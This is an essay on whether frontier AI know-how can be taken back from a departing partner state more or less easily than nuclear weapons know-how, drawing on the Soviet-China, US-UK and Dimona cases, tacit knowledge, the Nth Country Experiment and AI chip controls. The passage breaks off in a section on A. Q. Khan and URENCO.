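# Whether frontier AI know-how is more or less recallable than nuclear weapons know-how

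## What it would mean to recall know-how

Recalling know-how means depriving a state of knowledge that another state has shared with it. The problem arises when several states build a dangerous technology together and one of them later leaves. The departing state's scientists have read the designs, run the machines and attended the meetings. Its ministries hold copies of the reports, and some of the equipment may be on its territory. The remaining partners, who may now regard it as a rival, want to take back what it learned, or at least prevent it from using that knowledge. How far they can do this depends on the technology.

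The historical cases come from nuclear weapons. The question is newer for frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems of the day, but researchers already rely heavily on the nuclear comparison. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One idea under discussion is a research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that its member states run jointly. States that pooled their AI work this way would have to consider what happens when a member leaves.

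Three nuclear partnerships ended in a rupture of this kind. The United States and Britain developed the bomb together with Canada during the Second World War, but in August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which barred sharing nuclear information even with close allies (*What's the Context?*, a British government history blog, 2022). The Soviet Union agreed in 1957 to help China build nuclear weapons. In June 1959 it decided to withhold a promised model of an atomic bomb, and by August 1960 it had called home the last of its nuclear specialists (Shen and Xia, *Between Aid and Restriction*, 2012). France contracted in 1957 to supply Israel with a reactor at Dimona in the Negev desert. The French government officially ended its part in the project in 1960, but the French company Saint-Gobain went on building a plutonium plant there under a separate contract (Jewish Virtual Library, *Israel,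 the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65*, 2020).

In every case the recipient kept what it had learned and went on to build a bomb. Britain tested one in 1952 and China in October 1964. Israel secretly assembled its first devices on the eve of the 1967 war, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Three cases are weak evidence of how often recall fails, since a state that gave up after its supplier left would not appear on such a list. They do show that ending a partnership does not in itself recover the knowledge already shared. The McMahon Act stopped the flow of new information to Britain but did not remove what British scientists already knew. American officials recognised that these scientists were taking expert knowledge home from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs, and that this made Britain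 the next most likely country to develop one.

### Three senses of recall

To recall something, in the plainest sense, is to have the former partner return or destroy it. This works for objects, because inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh plutonium. It works less well for documents, because the former partner may have copied them and nobody can prove that no copy exists. When the Soviet specialists left China they took important blueprints, but Shen and Xia note that some left documents with their Chinese colleagues. Recall of this kind does not work at all for what people have learned. Moscow could order home the experts it had sent to China's nuclear industry (233 between 1955 and 1959), but it had no such power over the 260 or so Chinese trained under the same programme.

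Even a supplier's own experts may evade a recall order. In Cohen's *Interview with André Finkelstein* (1993), Finkelstein, a retired official of the French atomic energy commission, repeated a colleague's story that Paris had told the company working on Dimona to dismiss all its staff. The company obeyed, and on the same day the Israelis started another company and hired the same people to finish the job. The story is second-hand and Finkelstein laughed as he told it, but Saint-Gobain's continued work at the site lends it some support.

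The second sense of recall is denial of use, in which the former partner keeps the knowledge but lacks an input it needs to apply it. In 1960, for example, nobody could take back the training of China's nuclear engineers, but its use could still be denied. The plants where they were to use it depended on Soviet equipment, and of the thirty nuclear industrial projects that the Soviet Union had promised to help build, nine shut down entirely for lack of equipment and materials. The engineers at those nine sites could do very little with what they knew. Soviet leaders had reasoned similarly a year earlier. In a June 1959 letter telling Beijing that the model bomb would not be coming for the time being, they argued that China needed at least two more years to produce the nuclear material for a bomb and would not need the full technical data before then.

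Denial lasts only while the former partner can neither buy the missing input nor make it. With nuclear weapons, the knowledge the partner keeps helps it make the input. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, warns that even a complete cut in the supply of nuclear materials would not be enough, because people with weapons knowledge can make more. China did so, and Shen and Xia conclude that the Soviet withdrawal hampered the Chinese programme but did not prevent the 1964 test. Denial also did not cause all of the delay. Some projects stalled because the designs were incomplete or because Chinese engineers had not yet mastered the techniques. The Soviet Union could not recall that knowledge because it had never fully passed it on.

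Knowledge can also go out of date, so that a state keeps its documents and engineers but they no longer give it an edge. The remaining partners can bring this about without the leaver's cooperation, and without controlling its supplies, if they advance faster than it does. The shelf life of a piece of knowledge is how long it gives its holder an advantage or a usable capability, and it can be very short. Finkelstein recalled that French scientists in the de Gaulle years used to visit American laboratories and come home with unclassified results that were not yet in print. Publication took at least six months, so a visit gave them a lead of about six months, until the results were published. He thought this lead was worth thousands of times the cost of the trip.

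Know-how can still provide a usable capability after it stops providing an advantage, though. The Soviet Union would not share anything more advanced than its 1951 bomb with China. By the late 1950s Soviet designers had moved well beyond that device, so it was little help in keeping up with them, but it could destroy a city as well as ever. Old know-how is therefore worth less to a state competing for the lead, which needs something close to the most advanced know-how, than to a state that wants a deterrent, which needs a weapon that works.

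### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Whether know-how can be recalled depends a good deal on whether anyone has written it down. Carrigan borrows a distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two scholars of nuclear weapons design. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, as in a blueprint or a computer file, so people can store it, copy it and send it to somebody they have never met. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that come from practice and that documents do not fully convey. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal on intelligence, quotes the chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, as saying that "we can know more than we can tell."

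Carrigan gives an example from Iran, where engineers had plenty of written information about centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions a minute. Many of the centrifuges still went out of balance and broke apart. The engineers eventually found that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands instead of fabric gloves, and the traces of sweat they left were enough to unbalance the machines.

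Once somebody has found that remedy, it fits into one line of a manual, so the boundary between the two kinds of knowledge moves. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first it worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands", but that skill is now built into a standard machine that anyone can order.

A state that wants its knowledge back can list the explicit items and demand their return, but copies may remain. It can't recover tacit knowledge this way, because people who hand over a skill still have it. Tacit knowledge is harder to copy, though, and a former partner with only a few skilled people may lose it as they retire.

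### What there is to recall

An atomic bomb gets its energy from a chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. Only certain materials, called fissile materials, can sustain this fast enough to explode. For practical purposes, these are highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and both are hard to obtain. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the variety a bomb needs. Enrichment raises that share, a laborious process now usually done with centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside a reactor as uranium fuel is used up, and a chemical plant, such as Saint-Gobain's at Dimona, then has to separate it from the spent fuel.

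Dennis's list of what a state needs for a bomb, which he calls incomplete, includes fissile material, physicists and chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, institutions able to manage a huge construction project, and somewhere to test. One partner could give another only designs, test data, skilled people, plants and fissile material in a form that it could later ask for back. Test data are measurements taken during explosions. They are useful beyond the device being tested, because weapons designers also use them to check the computer programs that simulate detonations. Dennis cites research which found that 10 to 30 per cent of American nuclear tests served to confirm those programs rather than to try out a particular weapon.

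A partnership usually transfers several of these things at once. The 1957 Dimona agreement covered both hardware and technological aid (Cohen and Burr, 2015, *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project*). A supplier that wants to undo such an agreement therefore has to deal with a reactor, drawings and experienced people, and its chances of success differ for each.

A modern AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its weights. The weights start out random, so the program is useless until training sets them. To train a language model, for example, the developer's computers have the program guess the next word in a passage of text, measure how far off the guess was, and adjust all the weights slightly to reduce the error. After an enormous number of repetitions, the program predicts text well and has learned grammar, facts and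 some ability to reason. Further rounds of training then reward it for good answers and for finishing tasks. When training stops, the weights stay fixed. Running the finished model, whether to answer a question or write software, is called inference.

Training and inference both use compute (processing power), which comes mainly from specialised chips. A frontier training run occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months, but one copy of the finished model can do useful work on a small fraction of that number.

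A model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips for inference can run the model. An owner can instead offer hosted access, keeping the model on its own servers while others send it questions over a network. A partner with only hosted access has no weights to return, so the owner can end the partner's use of the model by closing the account, although the partner keeps the answers it has already collected.

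Besides the weights, an AI project has training code, data, chips, skilled people and algorithmic insights. The skilled people know which experiments are worth running and what to do when a training run goes wrong. Algorithmic insights are techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper to build or run. For example, doing arithmetic with fewer digits in each number lets the same chips get through more work. Some insights are written down in code or a paper, but if one is simple enough, a researcher may also remember it from a meeting and pass it on without a document.

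| Form | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and files | Designs; test data | Code; training data; written algorithmic insights |
| What people carry with them | The skill of designers, machinists and plant engineers | The skill of researchers and engineers; remembered algorithmic insights |
| Physical things | Plants; fissile material | Chips |
| Finished product in a file | None | Model weights |

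Chips and weights fit the nuclear comparison least well. Several of the works in Hatz's review treat chips as the counterpart of fissile material, because governments can control a tangible product with a concentrated supply chain. But the plutonium in a bomb can be used only once, while a chip works for years, so in that respect a chip is more like a production plant. Weights have no nuclear counterpart. Hatz reports a similar view from researchers who study the control of compute, who say that releasing trained weights creates a proliferation risk with no direct nuclear parallel. Someone with a bomb design still needs a plant and fissile material, whereas someone with a weights file has the finished product and needs only the chips to run it, even without knowing how to train another model.

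## Three positions on which know-how is easier to recall

Writers on AI policy disagree on whether frontier AI know-how is easier or harder to recall than nuclear weapons know-how. Some expect it to be harder, because software can be copied freely and AI has no counterpart to plutonium. Others think suppliers could deny the use of AI at least as well as they deny the use of a bomb design, because so few firms can make the chips. Some researchers split AI know-how into parts and expect the parts to differ in how easily they can be recalled.

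Most of this debate is about non-proliferation, which means stopping a state from getting a technology. Its arguments about keeping secrets apply somewhat less well to recall, because the former partner has already been inside the project. Its arguments about withholding supplies apply almost unchanged, since a state that has left a partnership needs chips or uranium as much as one that never joined.

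### AI is harder to recall

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, object to plans for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also think the differences between the two technologies outweigh the similarities. Put together and applied to a former partner, their reasoning runs as follows:

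1. Anyone who holds a trained model or a written technique can copy it any number of times.
2. Companies profit from making their models widely available, so a state that loses one model can often find another that is nearly as good.
3. The supplier then has to rely on denial of use, which needs an input that the former partner can get nowhere else.
4. Nuclear weapons need such an input, plutonium or enriched uranium, and AI does not.
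5. AI know-how is therefore harder to recall than nuclear know-how.

Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody can get without them. Their argument depends mostly on the claim that AI has no such input. They accept that chips come closest, but argue that chips fall short because smugglers move them despite the controls, the few firms that dominate production will not always do so, and better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. On this view, export controls delay competitors but do not shut them out.

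The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a similar argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, they write, but states could enforce it to some degree because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. They expect a similar regime for AI to erode constantly. A single breakthrough that made models cheaper to train might be enough to undermine it.

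Klyman and Piliero take a milder position. They accept that AI depends on a finite physical input, and that governments could use that input to limit who builds the most advanced models. Their doubts are about what happens once a model exists. Moving reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists across a border attracts attention, whereas very little can stop the spread of a model that its developer has openly released. This position is easier to defend, and it gives nearly as much reason to doubt that recall would work, because a former partner that already has a finished model does not have to build one.

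They also point out that a nuclear supplier can share some of the technology without sharing the dangerous part. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. AI can't be divided this way, since a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. A nuclear supplier that withholds the dangerous part from the start has less to recall later, but partners in a frontier AI project would find it much harder to withhold anything comparable.

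Another of Horowitz and Kahn's arguments works against this position. They say that even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon transforms a state's standing, while the value of AI depends on its performance. If that is right, a former partner's AI know-how, unlike an old bomb design, loses value as others move ahead. AI know-how would then be easier to recall in the sense that it goes out of date. They partly answer this argument by saying that models behind the frontier may be good enough for most business uses and for core military functions such as intelligence and logistics. A state that wanted only those uses would not much mind how far ahead the leaders were.

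### Whether secrecy could protect a lead

Letting know-how go out of date works as a form of recall only if the remaining partners can keep their new ideas secret. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) gives reason to doubt that they could. In it, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, looks at how the Soviet Union spied on the American and British bomb programmes during and just after the Second World War.

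Soviet spies repeatedly obtained important secrets about the bomb. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of Britain's secret report on the bomb, at about the time American scientists learned of its contents. In March 1943 Soviet intelligence learned that reactors make plutonium and that plutonium could fuel a bomb, roughly two years after an American team had first isolated the element. In October 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory where the bombs were designed, passed on a very detailed account of the plutonium bomb. Ord estimates from this record that even a group with security as tight as Los Alamos's would have its key ideas stolen within about two months to two years of each breakthrough.

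Secrecy itself sometimes gave information away. In 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that the names of prominent physicists had started to disappear from the journals, and inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb. After the war they compared two editions of an official American report sentence by sentence and found that a line about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission suppress the chain reaction, had been removed. They concluded from the removal that the problem was important.

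Ord concludes from this evidence that safety research can't wait until a leading AI group has a comfortable lead. The same estimate is discouraging for anyone who hopes to recall know-how by advancing faster than a former partner. That partner might never be more than two years behind in ideas, and it would have advantages that the Soviet Union lacked, such as staff who had worked on the project openly and knew whom to ask.

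Ord raises the objection that only the Soviet Union spied this successfully. It had invested heavily in its networks, and sympathy for communism brought it recruits who were often disgusted by offers of payment. Ord thinks the objection has some merit but still expects spying to remain very effective. He adds that secrets may be much harder to keep in peacetime, or in a commercial setting, than they were in a wartime laboratory. This is the part of his argument that suggests AI know-how is harder to recall than nuclear know-how.

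The secrets that leaked were nuclear ones, so the history alone can't show that AI know-how is harder to recall. It also shows that a leaked idea may be of little use without the means to apply it. Ord divides the work on the bomb into "insight", sudden progress by talented people, and "grind", steady progress that money and labour can buy. Scientific work made up only 8 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost, while separating uranium-235 from ordinary uranium took about 60 per cent. Spies could pass on the insight, but the Soviet Union still had to do the grind, and it did not test a bomb until 1949. If frontier AI takes a comparable amount of grind, a former partner could leave with every important idea and still have most of the work left to do.

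### AI can be denied at least as well

Those who think the use of AI can be denied base their case on controlling the chips that carry out its computation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, likens training a model to enriching uranium. He proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material to states that fail to comply with IAEA safeguards.

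*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Belfield co-wrote, made the analogy with enrichment earlier. Enriching uranium and training a model both take a great deal of capital, and their products can serve safe or harmful purposes. Both also involve quantities that regulators can measure, namely how far uranium has been enriched and how many operations a chip performs per watt.

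Applied to a state that has left a partnership, the argument has these steps:

1. A state needs large numbers of advanced chips to train a frontier model and to run it on a large scale, and more compute makes for better models.
2. A handful of firms in a few allied countries control the production of those chips, so if they refuse a customer nobody else can step in.
3. Chips are physical goods, which governments can count and trace.
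4. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a state can't stay at the frontier by living off a stockpile.
5. Former partners can therefore deny a state the use of its AI knowledge at the frontier at least as well as they could stop a state with a bomb design from obtaining fissile material.

The words "at least as well" are based on Belfield's claim that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control have between six and 59 manufacturers each. Chris McGuire, who worked on American chip controls in the Biden White House, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* that the controls also do more harm to a state short of chips over time, because each new frontier model takes more chips to train and keeping up becomes more expensive.

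Hendrycks and colleagues describe two measures besides compute security, their term for knowing where advanced chips are and keeping them from smugglers. Information security protects model weights and research ideas, and AI security adds safeguards so that models detect and refuse malicious requests. Against a former partner, information security can protect later work but not what the partner has already learned. Safeguards still help if the partner had only hosted access, but a partner that holds the weights can remove them. Compute security is therefore the main protection left after a break-up.

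Chips might be better suited to recall than uranium in one respect. Hendrycks and colleagues note that engineers design chips, and so can build controls into them. A chip could estimate its position from the time signals take to arrive from known landmarks, accurately enough to show whether it is in the right country. It could also stop working unless its electronic licence was renewed periodically. Former partners could then disable hardware already on the leaver's territory, which nobody can do to a store of plutonium. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect such features to give perfect security, and want them to supplement export controls.

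Hendrycks and colleagues also direct their non-proliferation plan at different opponents, namely terrorists and small pariah states. They think it implausible that an AI company could protect its information against a superpower. For instance, many researchers at American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and forcing them out would send their talent abroad. They rely on deterrence against great powers, with each side able to sabotage the other's AI projects. They also concede that publishing a model's weights is irreversible. Their argument therefore supports denying chips to a small state that leaves a joint project, but it gives much less support to recalling anything from a large state.

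Belfield's version is closer to the case of a joint project because he proposes one. The United States and its allies would train frontier models together with private companies, and access to chips would be a key incentive for taking part. If a member that left also lost its access to chips, the others would have a means of denial from the first day. Belfield assumes that AI will keep improving mainly through more compute. He says his proposals would be much less motivating if that trend failed, or if developers found much more efficient algorithms or good ways to spread training over many sites.

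The enrichment analogy stops holding once training ends, because model weights, unlike enriched uranium, can be copied. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the limits of the comparison. Another is that chips are not radioactive, so the border detectors that find nuclear material will not find them. Refusing to sell new chips may stop a former partner from training the next model, but the partner can still run the model it already has on the chips it already owns. Belfield's point about stockpiles is also about staying competitive at the frontier, so it applies less to a state that is content to run an older model.

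Politicians and executives use the comparison more loosely. In January 2026, as Washington moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said in an interview published by Bloomberg that doing so would be "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (*Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). He was likening chips to the finished weapon, whereas Belfield's analogy requires only that they resemble the material and the plant.

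### The answer differs by part

Horowitz and Kahn write mainly about models and techniques, and Belfield mainly about chips, so both sides could be right about the part of AI they have in view. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, separate two kinds of AI know-how that such arguments tend to run together. A developer can centralise its model weights on secured servers, they say, but algorithmic insights resist this because they are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Their subject is theft and leakage, but the distinction applies just as well to partners who part company:

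1. AI know-how consists of parts that sit in different places and pass through different numbers of hands.
2. The owner of a model can keep every copy of the weights by giving its partners only hosted access.
3. Researchers can't work with an insight unless they know it, so partners who do research together can't withhold insights from each other in the same way.
4. Some AI know-how may therefore be easier to recall than its nuclear counterpart and some harder, depending on the part and on how the partners shared it.

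Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider protecting insights harder than protecting weights but "not intractable", and recommend dividing up information so that few people know all of it. Partners in a joint project would have to keep information from each other in this way from the start, which might defeat much of the purpose of working together.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) divides the problem similarly, with separate measures for chips, for models able to do AI research, and for algorithms and data. For algorithms and data, it cites as a precedent the American "born secret" doctrine, which classifies information about nuclear weapons design by default.

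How easy know-how is to recall overall depends on how its parts combine. If a former partner needs every part, the others have to withhold only one, so recall is as easy as withholding the part that is easiest to control. For example, according to the 2026 paper on verification, a group that wanted to automate forbidden AI research would, under most plausible regimes, need both unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable enough model, so taking away either would stop it.

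But one part can sometimes make up for another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe insights as force multipliers for compute, since a better technique achieves the same performance with fewer chips. An open-weight model might likewise replace the weights that a partner lost when its hosted access ended. Much of the disagreement between Horowitz and Kahn on one side and Belfield on the other is about how well such substitution would let a state manage without the best chips. Neither side denies that only a few firms make those chips at present.

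### What the nuclear comparison is for

AI and nuclear weapons are often compared despite their many differences. The 43 works in Hatz's review fall into four groups, on the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Hatz searched for works that make the comparison, so the number does not show what share of all AI research uses it. Some important policies, including the European Union's AI Act, draw on other models such as product safety law. Nuclear models appear to dominate mainly in proposals about catastrophic risk and international security, which would include proposals for a joint AI project.

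Hatz defends the comparison by arguing that several of its uses do not depend on the technologies being alike. It supplies concepts. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, the threat of mutual ruin that deterred nuclear war, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". It also offers warnings from failed policies, such as the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Finally, it widens the range of policies that people will take seriously, since statesmen once discussed giving up control of the bomb to an international body.

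This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it can't settle whether AI know-how is recallable. The idea of denying use, for instance, helps in thinking about AI even if nobody can deny anyone chips for long. But the claim that a lack of chips will hold back a former partner as a lack of plutonium would is true only if the two inputs behave alike in the relevant respects. Hatz accepts that transferring a policy directly from nuclear weapons to AI requires a closer similarity than other uses of nuclear history do.

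### Where the positions part

The disagreement comes down to five questions of fact.

1. How much nuclear weapons knowledge lives in people, and how much in documents? If most of it is tacit, a supplier that calls its experts home takes a good deal away with them, and nuclear know-how is more recallable than its long paper trail suggests. If the documents are enough, it has less of an advantage over AI.
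2. What does a copy of a model's weights give its holder? Those who think AI is harder to recall treat the copy as a finished product that its holder can use indefinitely. Its value would be smaller if the holder also needed many chips, skilled staff and regular updates.
3. How do training methods spread? If they leave easily through papers, conversations and changes of job, guarding the weights protects only part of what a project knows.
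4. Do chips restrict AI as fissile material restricts bombs? Belfield's case depends on a yes. Horowitz and Kahn expect smuggling, new producers and better algorithms to wear the restriction away.
5. How quickly does each kind of knowledge go out of date? Rapid ageing would let the remaining partners recall AI know-how simply by moving ahead, provided that their new ideas did not leak and that the former partner had no use for an older model.

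## How nuclear weapons knowledge is kept, moved and lost

People carry much of nuclear weapons knowledge in their heads, and weapons programmes can lose parts of it when those people retire. Scholars disagree about how much could be lost. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that the loss could be great enough to uninvent nuclear weapons.

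### Whether the bomb can be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi largely reject the common view that the bomb cannot be uninvented because the knowledge of how to make it will always exist. In a newspaper summary of their argument, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they accept that textbook physics would survive anything short of a social catastrophe. But they argue that designing and building a weapon also takes tacit knowledge, which is lost if the people who have it die without training successors. A state that later wanted a bomb could not simply copy the old one and would have to go through something like the original invention again. They add that a ban on nuclear tests could also cause some of this loss, presumably because designers would no longer find out whether their judgement was right.

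MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence begins with the Manhattan Project. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Half a century later, the work still depended on experience. Designers at Los Alamos and at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, told MacKenzie and Spinardi that computer programs of up to a million lines did not remove the need for human judgement.

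Such judgement takes a long time to acquire. According to Dennis, an American weapons laboratory needs roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about 50 people at that level. If a supplier called a group like this home, its partner would lose judgement it could not quickly replace.

The partner might not need to replace it, though. Dennis describes the designers' skill as knowing what seemingly minor changes to a design will do, which matters most to a state that keeps improving its weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly, and say that South Africa to some extent did, so they are right to call the bomb's uninvention "qualified". Losing expert designers would hurt a state with an advanced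 arsenal much more than one content with a few simple bombs.

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, has replied that weapons knowledge is spread across many trades and that it changes form instead of vanishing. Dennis's account supports the first claim, since working devices also depended on the tacit knowledge of the people who machined the raw materials and assembled the weapons. Dennis's example of PCR, in which a machine took over a technician's skill, supports the second. If Sims is right, little weapons knowledge would be lost if 50 designers retired, because machinists, chemists and explosives experts would still know their trades and some of the designers' skill would survive in software and equipment.

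Because nuclear weapons knowledge is spread across many trades, a supplier can't take it back by withdrawing one small group, and a former partner will probably keep useful pieces of it. But the former partner needs all the trades at once, and may have good physicists but nobody who can machine plutonium.

Later work on disarmament has moved towards this broader view. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats a weapons programme as a large system of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings, and argues that lasting disarmament would mean undoing all of it, with the erosion of tacit knowledge only one part of the process. A state could choose to do this to its own programme, but former partners could hardly impose it if the state were determined to continue.

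### What happened when others copied the bomb

The Soviet Union and Britain both set out to copy the American plutonium bomb. Soviet designers had the measurements and descriptions that Klaus Fuchs had passed to Moscow, and Britain had Fuchs himself and other scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. Both countries still took longer than the Manhattan Project had taken to produce the original, with the Soviet effort taking four years. In Dennis's view, both had to reinvent tacit knowledge that the Americans already had.

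Those delays reflect more than missing skill. The Soviet Union was building an entire nuclear industry in a country devastated by war, and MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that producing plutonium there required a massive effort. Britain also had to make its own plutonium. The practical problems British designers had are better evidence of missing skill. The wartime Americans had assembled their weapon in flight, but this gave the British real problems. They feared that their weapon might arm itself, and ended up with a somewhat different design. Their experience at Los Alamos was evidently not enough for them to reproduce the weapon made there.

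Livermore offers a comparison in which fissile material was not the obstacle. The United States founded the laboratory in 1952, and its designers had access to all the explicit knowledge at Los Alamos. Their first two tests still failed, and one explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. Dennis takes the failures as a sign of how little documents convey, even to well-trained people in the same country. He also gives another explanation, which is that the Livermore designers wanted weapons completely different from those of Los Alamos and tried new materials and techniques. They might have done better by copying a Los Alamos design, so the failures show more about the difficulty of inventing from documents than about the difficulty of copying from them.

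An expert's help in person can be worth more than many published papers. In the 1930s Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many articles on the cyclotron, an early machine for smashing atoms, but other laboratories often could not build one without help from one of Lawrence's students. Merle Tuve, an outstanding experimental physicist in Washington, hired a Berkeley graduate to make sure his cyclotron would work. Dennis, relying on a 2011 IAEA report and later commentary, says that Iran also appears to have brought in an expert, the former Soviet weapons scientist Vyacheslav Danilenko, to teach how to make electronics for fast-acting detonators.

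Such cases make it harder for a supplier to recall tacit knowledge by withdrawing its staff, since one person who stays behind or returns may supply the missing skill. But they are unusual. Carrigan found that states that build a bomb, or come close, almost never recruit foreigners for significant parts of the work. They send their own scientists abroad to train, often under a civilian energy programme, and then bring them home. South Africa did this from the early 1960s. Five of its laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and at least one of them later ran the country's Atomic Energy Board.

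Carrigan thinks governments have tended to watch the wrong people. After the Cold War, the United States funded programmes to keep Russian weapons scientists employed so that they would not sell their skills abroad. But few officials monitored the students arriving in Russia. By 2003, Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites. A partnership produces many such trainees, and the supplier can't recall them when the partnership ends, as the Soviet Union found in China.

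Dennis concludes that a shortage of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" rather than a "show stopper". A programme that lacks this knowledge will probably fail more often early on, cost more and take longer. How much longer depends on what the programme already has, and his cases do not give a general figure.

### A bomb designed from the library

In 1964, before China's first nuclear test, Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment to find out how far a country could get toward a bomb without secret information. The name refers to the unknown next state to acquire the bomb. The National Security Archive has published the project's surviving documents. The laboratory chose two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of the three was familiar with nuclear weapons.

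The rules allowed them to read only unclassified publications and to ask for unclassified computing and technical support. They had to design a weapon that, if a small nation built a few, would have "a significant effect on their foreign relations". They communicated with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that they couldn't judge from anyone's expression whether they were on the right track.

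The physicists chose to design an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze plutonium from all sides. A gun-type bomb, like the one dropped on Hiroshima, would have been easier; it fires one piece of uranium into another. They thought implosion was more efficient and better suited to future development, and admitted that they also found it a more appealing problem. Two Livermore physicists who reviewed the work remarked that a real government might care less about an appealing problem and more about quick results.

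Dobson and Selden had a first complete design by December 1965 and a final one a year later. The work took three person-years. The weapon was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aeroplane or a truck, and the drawings were apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to work from. After their last briefing, James Frank, an experienced Livermore designer, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

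Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes that the limiting factor was access to plutonium and uranium, not scientific know-how. This seems right for the design of a simple bomb. Three able newcomers worked one out from published material. A former partner whose scientists had seen a real design would need even less help, so demanding the return of the blueprints would achieve very little.

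However, nobody built the weapon, and the experiment did not show that the three could have made one. In Frank (1967), *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*, the designers explain that when they needed an experiment or some of the larger calculations, they made a written request, and the committee played the part of the support groups that a real country would have had. Senior staff at Livermore provided the replies. The imaginary country therefore had beginners as its designers, but one of the best weapons laboratories in the world was checking whether its parts would work. A real country would also have had to train explosives experts, metalworkers and electronics engineers.

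The country would also have needed industrial facilities, and the report's cost estimates assumed explosives factories, fabrication shops and a bunker for measurements. To make 50 kilograms of plutonium, it would need a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants, which would cost about $60 million in the prices of the time. It would then need several hundred staff and 100 tons of uranium, at about $10 million a year. Frank told audiences that the designers were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and he did not think that just any three physicists would have succeeded.

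In some ways the experiment was harder than real life. The physicists worked part-time for much of it and spent a lot of time wording their requests. Frank thought they had missed the feedback of defending ideas in front of equally talented colleagues. But unlike the scientists at Los Alamos, they knew from the start that a bomb was possible and had twenty years of published research on explosives, shock waves and reactors.

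The result is compatible with MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, because most of the skills they describe are needed after the design exists on paper. Frank thought stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would consider knowledge and understanding much harder to transfer. It also matters which weapon the state wants. Dobson and his colleagues believed their fission bomb was credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon (a hydrogen bomb) without one. A supplier thus has more to withhold from a partner that wants advanced weapons than from one that would settle for a 1940s design.

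### What Khan took from URENCO

The closest case to a joint AI project is URENCO, a company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up in the early 1970s to enrich uranium with centrifuges for civilian power stations. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for one of its Dutch subcontractors, where he translated technical documents and could visit the enrichment plant. At the end of 1975 he returned to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and knowledge of which European firms supplied the parts.

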